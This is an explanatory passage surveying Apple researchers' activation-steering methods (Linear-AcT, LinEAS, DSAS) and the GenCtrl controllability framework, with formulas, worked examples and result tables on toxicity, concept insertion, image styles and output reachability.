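Here m_a and m_b are the means of the two lists, and ã and b̃ are the sorted values minus those means. In the example the means are 2 and 6, so the ã values are −1, 0 and 1 and the b̃ values are −4, 0 and 4. This gives ω = 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and β = 6 − 8 = −2, so the map T(a) = 4a − 2 turns {1, 2, 3} into {2, 6, 10}. A mean shift only adds the difference between the means. It gives {5, 6, 7}, which has the right centre but far too narrow a spread. When the researchers compared toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, they found that the spreads do differ in practice.

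Anyone implementing the method should use the formula in the conference paper. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) mistakenly printed Σb̃² as the denominator of ω in the preprint of the same title. In the example, this would make ω 0.25 and compress the three values to between 5.75 and 6.25.

### Strength, range and layers

A setting called λ determines how far each activation moves:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

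At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the activation reaches its target. In the example, an activation of 3 with λ = 0.5 becomes 6.5, halfway between 3 and 10. Earlier methods also have a strength setting, but it multiplies the added amount and has no natural maximum, so users have to find a good value by trial and error.

To remove something, Linear-AcT moves only activations between the smallest and largest values in A. With A = {1, 2, 3}, an activation of 7 stays at 7, because the examples give no information about where it should go. To add a concept, Linear-AcT moves every activation.

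Because changing an early layer changes what later layers receive, the researchers estimated the maps in order. They fitted the first layer's maps, ran the sentences through the model again with those maps in place, fitted the second layer's maps to the new activations, and continued to the last layer. This gave slightly better results than fitting all layers separately on the unmodified model, although the differences were within the variation between runs. A later method, *LinEAS* (2025), trains the maps of all layers together.

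Several older methods have the same form, ωa + β. Fixing an expert unit at its mean, as the group did in 2022, corresponds to ω = 0 with β equal to that mean. AurA has ω = α and β = 0. ActAdd, which adds the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, has ω = 1, as do methods that average such differences over many examples. The shared form makes the methods easy to compare but connects them only loosely, since any method that scales an activation and adds a constant fits it. AurA's scaling factor, for example, depends on how well a unit detects toxicity, not on a target distribution.

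### Text results

Rodríguez and colleagues tested toxicity on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B with 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured the share of continuations that were toxic, so the rates before intervention are much lower than in the AurA tests, which counted a prompt as toxic if at least one of its 25 continuations was. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to check for damage to the models' abilities. ITI, a rival method, trains a classifier to find the direction in which to shift activations. All figures are percentages.

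| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Gemma2-2B: MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic | Llama3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 53.0 | 5.57 | 65.5 |
| AurA | 2.12 | 53.0 | 1.90 | 65.5 |
| ITI | 0.74 | 52.6 | 1.60 | 64.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.54 | 51.6 | 1.38 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 51.3 | 1.35 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT reduced toxic text by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B, while MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points respectively. A plain mean shift did equally well, so matching the spread of the activations had no measurable further effect on toxicity, and most of the benefit came from moving the average. The mean shift tested used the group's λ and layer-by-layer estimation, so it differs from older methods.

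The table also shows each method on the type of layer where it worked best. AurA works only on MLP layers, which process each token separately. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied Linear-AcT to those layers in Llama3-8B, 2.23% of the text was toxic and the MMLU score fell to 61.9%, so AurA was better on both measures. Linear-AcT removed the need to search for a strength, but its results still depended on the choice of layer.

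The strength setting was most useful for adding concepts. For each of seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches, the researchers collected 700 sentences about it and 700 about other things. They had Gemma2-2B write 500 texts at each strength and used another language model to check whether the concept was present. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at λ ≈ 1, as the theory predicts, in a median of 87% of texts. Above that, the writing deteriorated and the concept became rarer. The mean shift peaked at about 2.5. ITI did equally well at about 5, but its best setting for toxicity had been 8 on one model and 3 on the other, whereas with Linear-AcT the user could know the right setting in advance.

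In one example, the model continued "Once upon a time". Without steering, it wrote about an old man who gathered mushrooms in a forest. At λ = 0.5, the story was about a woman who played soccer with her friends on Saturdays, and at λ = 1, the text was about the history of football.

The last text experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model avoids misleading or incorrect answers. The option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.05% to 26.00% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.46% to 33.22% on Llama3-8B, gains of 4.95 and 7.76 percentage points, but both steered models still got at least two-thirds of the questions wrong. The mean shift was again close, with gains of 4.02 and 7.42 points. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, an Apple web article from April 2025, mistakenly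 describes the Linear-AcT gains as "a 4.9x and 7.5x increase". The accuracies in the article's own tables rose by factors of only about 1.2 and 1.3.

### Styles and pink elephants

The same article announced that AcT would be a Spotlight, a distinction for selected papers, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The method also worked on image models. Rodríguez and colleagues tried it on fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.

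To teach a style such as watercolour or cyberpunk, they used 2,048 picture captions as the source and the same captions with style words added as the target. They generated images from 512 new captions and checked for the style with CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. On SDXL, the share of images in the style rose from about 12% to about 95% at λ = 1, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Lower values of λ gave a milder style, which is hard to achieve by rewording a prompt. ITI could also control style, but it needed λ = 2 on SDXL and tended to exaggerate the style and distort the scene. AurA produced only noisy images.

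Image models are known for drawing things that a prompt says are missing. When a prompt described a plate of food and added that "a pink elephant is missing", SDXL drew the elephant. To remove it, the researchers used source captions that mentioned a pink elephant and target captions that were the same but without it. As the strength λ increased, the elephant gradually disappeared. They did the same for gorillas and white bears. Linear-AcT removed the unwanted animal more effectively than ITI and kept more of the picture. But on FLUX it left some white bears and a gorilla in place, and at full strength it sometimes changed other parts of the image.

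### Limits of the method

Linear-AcT treats each unit separately, which makes the sorting trick possible but ignores how units vary together. Suppose that in harmless text one unit is high only when another is low. Separate maps can give each unit the right range of values and still produce moments when both are high, a combination that may never have occurred in the model's training. Each map is also a straight line, so if a unit's target values form two clusters, the map cannot split a single source cluster between them. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations form a single cluster, and they left non-linear maps and joint distributions to future work. The maps also depend entirely on the example sentences, as AurA's failure with "foolish" instructions illustrated.

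The size of the toxicity reductions depends on how toxicity is measured. The main classifier agreed only moderately well with Perspective API, the Google tool that RealToxicityPrompts originally used, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For AcT, the researchers also used a language model, Llama3-8B-instruct, to rate the same outputs. By that measure, toxic text fell from 13.4% to 4.1% on Gemma2-2B, a 3.2-fold reduction compared with 7.5-fold by the main classifier. On Llama3-8B, it fell 2.2-fold compared with 4.3-fold. Both methods showed a clear improvement, but the AcT paper, unlike AurA's, has no human evaluation to establish how large it was or whether the text became less coherent.

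## Joint training, selective steering and the limits of control, 2025 and 2026

Linear-AcT fits its maps one layer at a time and applies them to every token at the same strength. LinEAS, from 2025, trains the maps of all layers together, and DSAS, from 2026, sets the strength separately for each token. GenCtrl, also from 2026, deals with the more basic problem of measuring which outputs a user can get from a model at all.

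### Training all layers together

When Linear-AcT fits the maps for layer 10, it accounts for the changes in layers 1 to 9, but it never revises the change in layer 1 if that causes problems in layer 10. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) blamed this for the poor performance of such methods on text outside their examples. That paper is the first version of *LinEAS*. According to Apple's code release for *LinEAS*, the final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, with a new title and Valentino Maiorca as an additional author.

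LinEAS uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, ωa + β for each unit, but it learns ω and β gradually instead of calculating them from a formula. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the source sentences, such as toxic ones, through the model with the current maps in place.
2. Take the activations of the target sentences from the unmodified model.
3. For each unit, sort both lists of activations, pair them in order and average the squared differences.
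4. Add up these averages over all units and layers, and adjust every ω and β slightly to reduce the total.

The average in part 3 is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport of how far apart two distributions are. In the earlier example, where A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {2, 6, 10}, it is (1 + 16 + 49) ÷ 3 = 22, and it falls to 0 when the map turns A into B. If a change to an early layer improves the match there but makes it much worse in later layers, the total rises, so training discourages the change.

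With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS took 564 seconds for 1,000 steps, compared with 16 seconds for Linear-AcT. Developers only need to do this once per intervention, and most fine-tuning takes much longer than nine minutes. For image models, 50 larger steps are enough for most purposes, according to the code release.

The researchers tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set of 2,546 prompts. The table gives two small models' percentages of toxic continuations and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. "Instruction" means adding a request for a non-toxic continuation before the prompt.

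| Method | Qwen-1.5B: RTP | Qwen-1.5B: TET | Qwen-1.5B: MMLU | Gemma2-2B: RTP | Gemma2-2B: TET | Gemma2-2B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.00 | 23.09 | 60.95 | 4.00 | 13.39 | 53.03 |
| Instruction | 4.07 | 21.02 | 60.96 | 4.60 | 12.32 | 53.18 |
| ITI | 1.87 | 18.16 | 60.88 | 1.17 | 7.15 | 52.78 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 | 13.88 | 60.09 | 1.60 | 7.76 | 52.43 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 | 12.70 | 59.97 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 52.22 |
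| Fine-tuning | 1.07 | 7.94 | 60.78 | 0.83 | 3.47 | 52.56 |

The fine-tuned models had a large advantage because they were trained with rewards from the same classifier that scored the test. LinEAS matched them on RTP with about a tenth of the training time but fell behind on TET, especially with Qwen-1.5B.

Joint training improves on Linear-AcT for some models and makes little difference for others. LinEAS's improvement is clear on Gemma2-2B, but on Qwen-1.5B it is about as large as the variation between runs, and on DeepSeek-7B the two methods were level. On Qwen-7B, the size of the gap depends on the version of the paper. In the first version, LinEAS left 15.39% of TET continuations toxic and Linear-AcT left 16.04%. A summary of the final version gives 14.95% and 21.64%.

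### Changing fewer units

A map with ω = 1 and β = 0 leaves its unit alone. LinEAS can favour such maps by adding a penalty to the training total:

γ × Σ(|ω − 1| + |β|)

After each step, the program moves every ω towards 1 and every β towards 0 by a small fixed amount, and any value closer than that becomes exactly 1 or 0. If the amount is 0.01, an ω of 1.05 becomes 1.04, while an ω of 1.004 becomes 1. Units that contribute little are therefore left unchanged, and a larger γ leaves more units unchanged. A related penalty groups the maps by layer and can switch off all of a layer's maps together.

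The results in the table come from training without a penalty. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues raised γ until only about 1% of the maps still had any effect. Toxicity stayed about as low as with all the maps active, while perplexity and MMLU scores improved. Training for 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model, probably by overfitting to the 32 sentences.

The researchers also expected maps that change less to be easier to combine. They trained separate maps for day, night, elephant, football and fishing, with 50 sentences for each, and applied two at once to Gemma2-2B. The model generated 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each pair, and another language model checked them for the concepts.

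With a single map, Linear-AcT produced the concept in 82% of texts, against 73% for LinEAS without a penalty. With two maps, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of Linear-AcT's texts, compared with 16% for LinEAS without a penalty and 19% with a penalty. Even at 19%, about four texts in five lacked at least one concept, and asking the model to include both did almost as well, at 17%, with no training.

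LinEAS also did well on images. Ten people compared 100 sets of pictures in which ITI, Linear-AcT and LinEAS had each added a style to the same original. From each set, they chose the picture that best combined the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the original. They chose LinEAS in 63% of cases, Linear-AcT in 24% and ITI in 12%. An automatic comparison with the style description had shown hardly any difference between LinEAS (0.30) and Linear-AcT (0.29), so the human judgments are the better evidence.

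### Steering only when needed

LinEAS still changes harmless text as much as toxic text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with DSAS, a gate for any existing steering method. Alex Ferrando de las Morenas worked on DSAS at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, where co-author Jordi Gonzàlez is also based.

Let t be the list of a token's activations in one layer, and T(t) the same list after steering. DSAS replaces t with

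(1 − h)t + hT(t)

This is the formula that AcT uses for its strength λ, except that h, also between 0 and 1, changes from token to token. A simple classifier, a logistic regression, computes h. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations to get a score s, then converts s into a probability, h = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If full steering would change an activation from 3 to 10, the result is about 9.2 for a token with s = 2 (h = 0.88) and about 3.3 for a token with s = −3 (h = 0.05).

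Each layer has its own classifier, trained to distinguish source sentences, which show the unwanted behaviour, from control sentences that steering should leave alone. The control and target sentences can be of the same kind when the goal is harmless text in general, but a narrow goal, such as refusal, requires a broader control set, or the model may start refusing everything.

Nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, so the researchers trained the classifier on each sentence's average activations and then applied it to single tokens. With only 32 sentences in each group and more than a thousand activations per layer, a classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance, so they compressed the activations to five numbers before training. The gate adds very little computation.

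The researchers demonstrated the gate using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. The source was 32 sentences about bananas, the target was 32 refusals, and the control was similar sentences about other subjects. They then gave the model the start of a story about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the model continued the story with computer code under two of the three methods. With DSAS, it continued with an old man under all three, even at twice the strength.

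The results were more mixed on a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas. DSAS removed the bananas, and with LinEAS the monkey ate apples and a pear instead. With CAA, which adds the average difference between two sets of examples, the text became nonsense about a file. The target sentences were all refusals, but none of the printed continuations was. The gate can control when steering is applied, but the quality of the result still depends on the map.

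### Toxicity against usefulness

Stronger steering usually reduces both toxicity and a model's general ability, so a fair comparison must consider both. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength of each method and plotted toxicity against perplexity and MMLU. DSAS gave a better trade-off with every steering method they tried. For the table, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity on TET while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%. All figures are percentages.

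| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |

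CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer are rival methods that also adapt to the input. CAST, for example, makes a yes-or-no decision about intervening. Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine pairings, which strongly supports the gate. The choice of map had a less consistent effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, both CAST and the simple gated CAA beat gated LinEAS. The unsteered rates differ from those in the LinEAS tests, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

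The gate and the LinEAS maps can also be trained together, with an extra penalty for changing the control sentences. Without that penalty, h goes to nearly 1 for every input. Joint training reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B to 0.91% in the best case but did worse than the separately trained gate on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

In image tests, the researchers tried to blur pictures only if they contained a chosen object, such as a banana or a castle. CAA alone blurred every picture. Adding DSAS left most pictures without the object clear, but it usually blurred the whole picture when the object was present, instead of just the object. DSAS also assumes that a weighted sum of activations can separate wanted from unwanted content. If it can't, h stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the intervention.

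Later researchers have built on these methods. *GAPS* (2026) extends DSAS with gates for individual units. One gate depends on whether a unit carries information about the behaviour, and the other on whether the unit needs changing at the current token. When both gates are fully open, GAPS is the same as DSAS.

Linear-AcT also serves as a baseline for newer methods. Wizwand's table of published results, *Toxicity Mitigation on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP)*, lists February 2026 figures for one of them, CHaRS. On Gemma2-2B, 2.93% of text was toxic without steering, 0.67% with Linear-AcT and 0.53% with CHaRS. Linear-AcT's 4.4-fold reduction is smaller than the 7.5-fold reduction in its original paper. On Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS had a clearer lead, with 1.03% toxic text against 1.80% for Linear-AcT.

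### Which outputs a user can reach

All of these methods assume that some intervention can produce the desired output. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with ideas from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer machines. Emily Cheng, the lead author, worked at Apple and Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona.

They treated a conversation as a system with a starting prompt, a series of user inputs and a measured result, such as the formality of the model's reply. Two definitions follow:

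- The reachable set contains every result that some series of inputs can produce from one given starting prompt.
- The controllable set contains the results that are reachable from every starting prompt. In practice, the researchers accepted results reachable from a large share of them, such as 90%.

Suppose a user opens with one of four greetings, then asks for a sentence of a certain length. If a length of five words is reachable after three of the greetings, it belongs to the controllable set at a threshold of 75% but not at 90%.

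Nobody can try every possible input, so the method samples them. It first divides the results into N bins, for example ten bands of formality. It then ignores any bin that the sampled inputs hit with a probability below p. To find all the others with confidence 1 − δ, it needs m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) ÷ log(1 − p))

The second term comes from bounding the chance that the samples miss a bin. The chance that m samples all miss a bin of probability p is (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m, and setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. For N = 10 and δ = p = 0.05, the result is 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. The formula works for any model because it doesn't depend on the model's internals.

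That covers only one starting prompt. For the controllable set, the method repeats the test from k prompts and keeps only the results found every time. k must be at least log(εδ′) ÷ log(1 − α), where α is the share of prompts allowed to fail, ε limits the error from wrongly included results and δ′ is the risk from sampling too few prompts. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, k is 57. The risks from the separate tests add up, so each test needs a smaller δ than before. With δ = 0.001, each prompt takes 180 samples, so the full procedure takes 10,260 conversations and gives an overall confidence of about 90%.

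### Formality and counting

In the main language test, a user asked for a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1, and a classifier scored the result. If the score was wrong, the next message gave the model the requested and actual scores and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. The conversation lasted up to five turns.

Without examples, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) could reach the full range, and all tended to write too formally. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every band by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The feedback often made models overshoot. For example, when told that a story was too formal, they made the next one too informal.

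A model can reach every band and still fail to give users what they ask for, for example by producing a formality of 0.3 only when the request is for 0.6. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between request and result. Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 with examples. Without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random answers.

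The researchers asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, a version of FLUX, reliably produced more objects when more were requested, with correlations above 0.9, but its median error was 3.52 objects. An object detector counted the objects, and its mistakes may account for part of the error. Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B controlled the length of a string almost perfectly, while image models were worse at placing an object in a chosen corner than at counting.

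These guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs, starting prompts and measuring tool. The researchers checked by hand that some input could produce the extremes of formality, so a failed test shows only that the sampled requests did not work. The language models were small, and control improved with size, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. GenCtrl can test activation steering as well as prompts, but these experiments used only prompts.

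### Faster recurrent networks

Suau also worked on ParaRNN, a 2025 project on recurrent neural networks that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. These networks read text one token at a time, and each step depends on the result of the previous one, which makes training slow. ParaRNN treats all the steps as one system of equations and solves them in parallel, up to 665 times faster than computing them in order. The team used it to train recurrent models with seven billion parameters.

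### Views on safety and misuse

The DSAS paper, dated 31 July 2026, lists Suau's affiliation as Apple. Its statements about risk, like those in the group's other papers, are joint statements by all the authors.

In the AcT paper, Rodríguez and colleagues cited concerns about the reliability, safety and misuse of generative models as the reason for work on steering. Their ethics statement acknowledges that a tool that can add or remove any concept could also be used for censorship or misinformation, and adds that steering is no reason to neglect clean training data or other alignment work. The first LinEAS paper stated that none of its possible social consequences needed special mention.

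Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also named censorship and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as possible misuses. They argued that the risk of misuse applies to activation steering in general and that DSAS adds no new ability to produce harmful content. That argument is fair for harmful content but less convincing for censorship, because users have fewer signs that a model has been altered when its behaviour changes only on a forbidden subject.

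GenCtrl makes the most direct recommendation, that developers should test whether they can control a model before they rely on that control. It suggests using such tests to compare control methods, study hostile inputs and inform policy. To keep the number of samples manageable, it proposes sorting results into two bins, safe and unsafe. With δ = p = 0.05, this takes only 72 samples per starting prompt, but the test could miss an unsafe result that occurs once in a hundred conversations. Lowering p to 0.001 to catch much rarer failures raises the number to 3,688.
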